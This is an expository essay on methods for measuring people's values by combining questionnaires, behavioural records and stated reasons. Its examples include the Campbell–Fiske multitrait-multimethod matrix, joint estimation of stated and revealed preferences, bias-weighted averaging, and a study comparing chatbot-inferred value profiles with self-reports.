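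A single act may not match a general value because another value took priority on that occasion. The man might have spent his spare money on his sister's rent. This would show that he put family above strangers, at least that month, but not that he was indifferent to strangers.

People can also behave better than their ratings suggest. A woman who gives benevolence a middling score may visit her sick mother every day. Modesty or a strict standard for what counts as kindness could explain the gap, but pretending to be kind could not. She may also visit out of duty or because nobody else will. If she keeps visiting after her brother offers to take over, necessity is no longer a good explanation.

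## Combining surveys and behavioural records

If a woman gives benevolence a middling score on a survey but visits her sick mother every day, researchers have two pieces of evidence about the same value. Combining them helps only if their errors are largely independent. If a man's wish to look kind raises both his survey ratings and his reports of his own conduct, the agreement between the ratings and the reports is poor evidence that he is kind.

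The cost of shared errors is easy to calculate. If two measures are equally accurate, each with an error variance of v, and their errors correlate at r, the error variance of their average is

v × (1 + r) ÷ 2.

With independent errors, the second measure halves the variance. With r = 0.8, it removes only a tenth of it.

Researchers can rarely calculate the correlation between two measures' errors, because they would need to know people's true values, so they have to estimate it from the ways each measure could go wrong. A questionnaire shares most of its errors with a model trained on questionnaire answers, but far fewer with a record of returned wallets. People who care about their reputation may still both rate honesty highly and return wallets when someone is watching, so acts that nobody else was likely to see are a better check on a survey than public ones.

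### Campbell and Fiske's table

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, gave psychologists a way to see how much of a score comes from the method rather than the trait. Their multitrait-multimethod table lists the correlations between several traits, each measured by several methods. They treat the independence of methods as a matter of degree. Agreement between very different methods is evidence that both measure what they are supposed to, while agreement between two nearly identical tests shows only that a test is reliable.

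One of their examples comes from a 1934 study of schoolchildren, which used peer ratings and a word-association test. These are the results for two of the traits, with each measure's reliability in brackets.

| | Courtesy, peers | Honesty, peers | Courtesy, word test | Honesty, word test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy, peers | (0.82) | | | |
| Honesty, peers | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
| Courtesy, word test | 0.13 | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
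| Honesty, word test | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | (0.38) |

Campbell and Fiske look first for a substantial correlation between two measures of the same trait. Here the two measures of honesty correlate at only 0.12. This correlation should also exceed those between different traits measured by different methods, but peer-rated honesty correlates slightly more with courtesy on the word test (0.14). Ideally, it should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, but peer-rated honesty and peer-rated courtesy correlate at 0.74. Finally, the traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method researchers use. Researchers need at least three traits to check this.

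The word test's unreliability does not explain the result. Even if both methods measured honesty perfectly apart from random error, their expected correlation would be at most √(0.80 × 0.38), or about 0.55. The peers probably formed a general good or bad opinion of each child and applied it to every trait, which psychologists call a halo effect. Edward Thorndike suspected one in 1920 when ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices correlated at 0.63.

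Self-ratings can fail in the same way. When officers and their subordinates rated the officers' leadership, only one of eleven aspects passed the second of these checks, with a correlation of 0.29. Ponizovskiy and colleagues' essay scores for benevolence also failed it, because they matched survey scores for conformity better than survey scores for benevolence.

Random error weakens the correlations in the original table, and the table includes no formal test of the differences between them. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, correct both problems. They measure each trait with several questions, estimate what the correlations would be without random error, and test the differences. They also argue that a difference between methods may be worth studying in its own right. If a man is more honest with his friends than with strangers, a researcher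 who treats the two settings as two methods of measuring one trait will discard that difference.

The table shows whether researchers can tell honesty from loyalty, but not which people put first. Like other methods based on correlations, it also works poorly for a value that everyone holds about equally.

### Fitting one set of weights to both sources

Economists long distrusted surveys because of hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would do and what they actually do. *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) describes how this attitude is changing and how economists have tried to combine surveys with records of behaviour. In joint estimation, a researcher fits one set of weights to both stated and actual choices, while letting the amount of error and the bias differ between the two sources.

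Tom, the invented man who kept finding wallets, can show how this works. When nobody was watching, he returned 50% of the wallets that contained $20 and 27% of those that contained $60. In a survey about imaginary wallets, suppose he says he would return 88% and 82%. The model is

actual log-odds = h − m × dollars

stated log-odds = k × (h − m × dollars) + b.

Here h is the pull of honesty minus the trouble of finding the owner, and m is the pull of each dollar. The bias b is how much Tom's wish to seem honest raises his stated log-odds. The scale k is lower if his survey answers are more erratic than his conduct, because erratic answers depend less on the amount of money.

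His behaviour gives h = 0.5 and m = 0.025, as before. The extra $40 lowers his actual log-odds by 1 but his stated log-odds by only 0.5, from 2 to 1.5, so k is 0.5. At $20 his actual log-odds are 0, so the bias b equals his stated log-odds of 2.

Surveys can also cover situations missing from the behavioural record. Suppose Tom has never found a friend's wallet, but says he would return 92% of friends' wallets containing $20. His stated log-odds are then about 2.5, or 0.5 higher than for a stranger's wallet. Dividing this 0.5 by k gives a difference of 1 in his actual log-odds. Returning a wallet to a friend rather than a stranger is therefore worth about $40 more to him, and the model predicts he would actually return 73% of friends' wallets containing $20.

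This prediction depends on k and b being the same for friends and strangers. If Tom exaggerates his loyalty more than his honesty, the $40 figure is too high. A researcher could not detect this mistake from the data, because the model has five unknowns and only five return rates to fit. With more kinds of wallet, a researcher could check whether the same k and b fit them all.

The equations also treat Tom's conduct as unbiased. That may suit an economist who wants to predict what he will do, but a researcher who studies his values may think that habit or weak will distorts his conduct. If his statements and his conduct are both biased, the researcher can learn from the choices only how far the two biases differ, and has to assume the size of one of them. Méango and colleagues object that earlier work relied on strong assumptions of this kind. Some economists, for example, attributed every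 gap between statements and actions to mistaken information.

### When both sources cover the same people

Méango and colleagues use people's statements to sort them into types, so the statements don't need to be accurate. In their example, job-seekers say how likely they would be to accept various jobs. One says 90% for every job, and another says 90% if the wage is high and 10% otherwise. Both may be exaggerating, but they clearly differ in how much they care about pay.

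Sorting people by their survey answers helps when a hidden trait affects both their circumstances and their choices. In an invented example, 100 workers say how likely they are to keep working. Half are keen and half are reluctant.

| | Keen | Reluctant | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell ill | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Fell ill and stopped working | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Stayed well | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Stayed well and stopped working | 4 | 6 | 10 |

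Overall, 35% of the ill workers stopped and 17% of the healthy ones did, so illness seems to add 18 percentage points. But among keen workers the figures are 20% and 10%, and among reluctant workers 40% and 30%. Illness adds only 10 points in each group. The rest of the gap arises because reluctant workers fell ill more often. To estimate what would happen if everyone fell ill, the researcher weights each group's rate by its share of all workers:

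0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 40% = 30%.

The method works only if differences in the trait that influences people's decisions also produce differences in their survey answers. It fails if reluctant workers claim to be keen because that sounds better. This problem is serious for research on moral values, since nearly everyone says honesty is important.

Survey answers also have to be precise. Méango and colleagues prove that if answers sort people only into broad bands, such as a 60–80% chance of working, the survey adds almost nothing to the record of choices unless the researcher makes further assumptions. This is true even when both sources cover the same people. The six-point scale of a value questionnaire could easily be too coarse.

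### When the sources cover different people

Often one group answers the survey and another appears in the records. Researchers may prefer this, because answering a survey can change what people do later. If both groups come from the same population, researchers can still work out a range of possible answers to their research question.

In the example, the records would show that 14 of the 40 ill workers stopped working, and the survey would show that 10 of the 40 were keen, but neither would show how many of the keen ones stopped. If all 10 did, the rates would be 100% for keen workers and 13% for reluctant ones, an average of 57%. If none did, the rates would be 0% and 47%, an average of 23%. So if everyone fell ill, between 23% and 57% would stop.

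That range is wide, but with the records alone it would run from 14% to 74%, because nobody knows what the 60 healthy workers would have done if they had fallen ill. If keen workers are no more likely to stop than reluctant ones, which is plausible, the upper limit falls further, to 35%.

Méango and colleagues applied the method to the Health and Retirement Study, which surveys about 20,000 Americans every two years. In 2016 some respondents under 65 estimated how likely they were to be working in two years if their health was good and if it was poor. The 2018 survey recorded their actual health and whether they were working. The analysis covers people who were aged 50 to 65 and in the labour force in 2016.

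| Evidence | People | Out of work in good health | Out of work in poor health | Effect of poor health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chances, taken literally | 880 | 14.3% | 38.5% | 24.2 points |
| Actual choices | 5,623 | 15.2% | 31.0% | 15.8 points |
| Actual choices, comparing people with similar stated chances | 879 | 17.6% | 31.3% | 13.8 points |

People expected poor health to affect their work much more than it seems to have done. Méango and colleagues conclude that hypothetical bias was a bigger problem here than hidden differences between people who fell ill and those who did not. The combined figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 4.2 points, so the true value could easily be the 15.8 estimated from actual choices. The figure is also valid only if the stated chances capture every hidden trait that matters. They seem to capture at least some, because people who later reported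 poor health had given lower chances of working under every scenario. Méango and colleagues also cannot rule out that being out of work led some people to describe their health as worse.

When the researchers ignored the links between individuals' answers and choices, the effect of poor health could be from about 4 to 23 points. The range narrowed to about 11 to 21 points when they assumed that health in 2016 had no direct effect on work in 2018, an assumption they admit is questionable.

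A study of values could use temptation in place of illness. Researchers could ask people how likely they would be to return wallets containing various sums, then compare how often people who gave similar answers return wallets holding small or large amounts. This would show how much money it takes to change honest conduct, which is evidence of how deeply people value honesty but not of where it ranks among their other values.

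### How the assumed bias changes the answer

When both sources estimate the same quantity, researchers can average them, giving more weight to the more precise one. Suppose a survey puts honesty's lead over loyalty at 2.0 on the log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.5, and behaviour puts it at 1.0, with a standard error of 1.0. The usual weight is 1 divided by the square of the standard error, which is 4 for the survey and 1 for behaviour. The combined estimate is

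(4 × 2.0 + 1 × 1.0) ÷ (4 + 1) = 1.8.

A standard error covers only the luck of the sample. If the survey may also have a bias of about 1.0 in either direction, the researcher should add the square of the bias to the square of the standard error. That gives 0.25 + 1.0 = 1.25, so the survey's weight falls from 4 to 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8, and the answer becomes

(0.8 × 2.0 + 1 × 1.0) ÷ (0.8 + 1) = 1.44.

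Other assumptions give other answers.

| Likely size of survey bias | Likely size of behaviour bias | Honesty's lead | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.80 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.44 | 0.75 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.89 | 0.47 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.62 | 0.88 |

Every row uses the same evidence, so the results differ only because of the assumed bias. If neither source is biased, a rough 95% range for honesty's lead is 0.9 to 2.7, which puts honesty clearly ahead. With a survey bias of about 1.0, the range is about 0 to 2.9, so the two values could be tied.

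The results give little help in choosing a row, because the two estimates differ by 1.0 and sampling error alone would typically produce a difference of about 1.1. Surveying more people would not solve the problem either. Even if the survey had no sampling error, a researcher who assumed no bias would ignore the behavioural records and report 2.0, while one who assumed a bias of about 1.0 would report 1.5.

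If researchers have good reason to think people exaggerate their honesty, they should subtract the likely exaggeration instead of only giving the survey less weight. For example, if the survey's estimate is 2.0 and the estimate from behavioural records is 1.0, subtracting 1.0 from the survey's estimate would make the two agree. The best way to estimate the correction is to use a similar case with good records, such as a comparison of the donations people report with the donations a charity received.

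### Letting people judge their own profiles

Researchers can also show people both results and ask which is right. In *AI and My Values*, 20 people in their twenties chatted with a chatbot for about a month, sending an average of 159 messages each. They also filled in the 57-item portrait questionnaire. A language model then predicted each person's answers using only their chats.

The two sets of value scores had a rank correlation of about 0.58. The model's answer was within one point of the person's own 64% of the time, but two random answers on a six-point scale would be that close 44% of the time. The model tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition.

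Participants then saw charts of both profiles, without labels, and chose the one that represented their values better. Fifteen of the 20 (75%) chose the questionnaire profile. If they had chosen at random, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time.

Self-recognition is not an entirely fair test of a questionnaire, because the answers and the judgement of the results both depend on the person's self-image. A man who wrongly believes he is generous will rate generosity highly, then recognise himself in a chart that makes him look generous. This shared error makes the questionnaire seem more accurate than it is.

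People can still notice mistakes that nobody else would. The model gave one participant a low score for wealth partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap but good kebab, and he found the connection forced. Some participants also noticed problems with their questionnaire answers. One realised she had misread some items, and another thought Koreans like her tend to pick answers in the middle of the scale. One participant attributed errors in surveys to people wanting to feel better about themselves, and errors in chats to a lack of context. If he is right, the two sources have largely independent errors, so they are worth combining.

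Reading the model's explanations could also lead people to abandon correct answers. The same participant had rated the security of his country 5 out of 6, while the model rated it 2 because the subject had never come up. He began to agree with the model after reading this explanation, although never mentioning a value is poor evidence that someone doesn't hold it.

These explanations cannot have swayed the choice between charts, because participants read them only afterwards. The researchers also included reversed profiles as a check, but most people could probably spot the opposite of themselves. Using the average profile of all participants as the alternative would be a harder test, since most people have similar priorities. If people cannot tell their own profile from the average, their approval of their own is weak evidence that it is accurate. Researchers could also ask close friends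 to choose, or test which profile better predicts something the person does later.

### Reading actions together with reasons

Researchers can never determine a person's goals from behaviour alone, so some computer scientists propose studying actions together with the reasons people give for them. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (2023) gives the example of Amber, who takes part in an online consultation about COVID-19 rules. Software infers from her votes and comments that her values differ from most people's. This may be because the list of values omits something she cares about, because the software misread her behaviour, or because her values really are unusual. To find out, the software can ask her why she supported a particular proposal, which she can answer more easily than a general question about whether she prefers freedom to safety.

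In *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues used data from a consultation in the Netherlands. Participants chose which COVID-19 restrictions to relax and could explain their choices, and they wrote about 60,000 opinions. One person who wanted nursing homes to allow visitors again wrote that loneliness was a bigger killer than the virus. Without the explanation, a researcher might have attributed the choice to a love of freedom. Liscio and colleagues used such opinions to build lists of values for particular subjects. On energy policy, they expect people to find it easier to choose between preserving the landscape and energy independence than between security and self-direction, and they expect the more specific choice to be more informative.

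The consultation asked people for advice, so it recorded what they recommended rather than how they lived. Explaining a choice was optional, and people who gave reasons may have differed from those who did not. People may also invent a respectable reason after choosing. A reason given to a researcher can have the same bias as a questionnaire answer, so the two should not count as independent evidence. Reasons people recorded for other purposes, for example in private diaries, are less likely to share that bias.

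Researchers can test a stated reason by working out what else it implies. If a woman says she returned a wallet because she felt sorry for the owner, she should be less inclined to return money a bank paid her by mistake. If she returns that too, honesty explains her behaviour better than sympathy does.

### A procedure for testing a precept

Researchers could start with precepts that have done well in at least one kind of evidence, such as keeping promises or not stealing from one's own group. They should add a few that they expect to do badly, such as seeking high status, to check that the procedure can tell strong candidates from weak ones. Each precept must be narrow enough that every source tests the same thing. "Be honest" covers both returning a stranger's wallet and telling a friend that his manuscript is bad, and many people would do only one of these. "Return lost property even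 when nobody is watching" is much easier to compare with conduct.

Before collecting any data, researchers should write down which results would lower a precept's rank.

| Source | Result that would lower the rank | Result that should not count |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated ratings or forced choices | Other precepts usually beat it, or its lead disappears when answers are anonymous | One person changes one answer |
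| Questions about trade-offs and reasons | People give it up for a small benefit, or want it only as a means to something else | People cannot say why they hold it |
| Records of conduct | People who could easily follow it stop when nobody is watching | People break it when they have no real alternative |
| Writing and ethnographies | People openly reject it or praise those who break it | Nobody mentions it |
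| Evidence from different dates | People drop it once others stop rewarding it | The word for it goes out of use |

Ratings measure a value's importance, trade-offs and choices that require sacrifice test its depth, and evidence from different dates tests its durability. A value that people rate highly but abandon for a few dollars is important but shallow. Averaging the two results would hide this, so researchers should rank values separately on importance, depth and durability.

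When two sources disagree about the same property, researchers should first check that both tested the same precept among similar people. They should then look for an obstacle, such as poverty, that kept people from acting on the precept. If there is none, researchers can show people their own answers and conduct side by side, since people often correct contradictions once they see them. Researchers can check any reasons people give against other things those people have done. If the sources still disagree, researchers should combine them under several assumptions about bias. If a plausible change in the assumed bias reverses the order of two precepts, they should report a tie.

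Suppose people in a town rank keeping promises first in importance, but court records show that many of them fail to repay their debts. If nearly all the defaulters had lost their jobs, researchers should leave promise-keeping's rank unchanged. If borrowers with plenty of money default just as often when the lender is unlikely to sue, researchers should rank promise-keeping lower for depth, while still ranking it first for importance.
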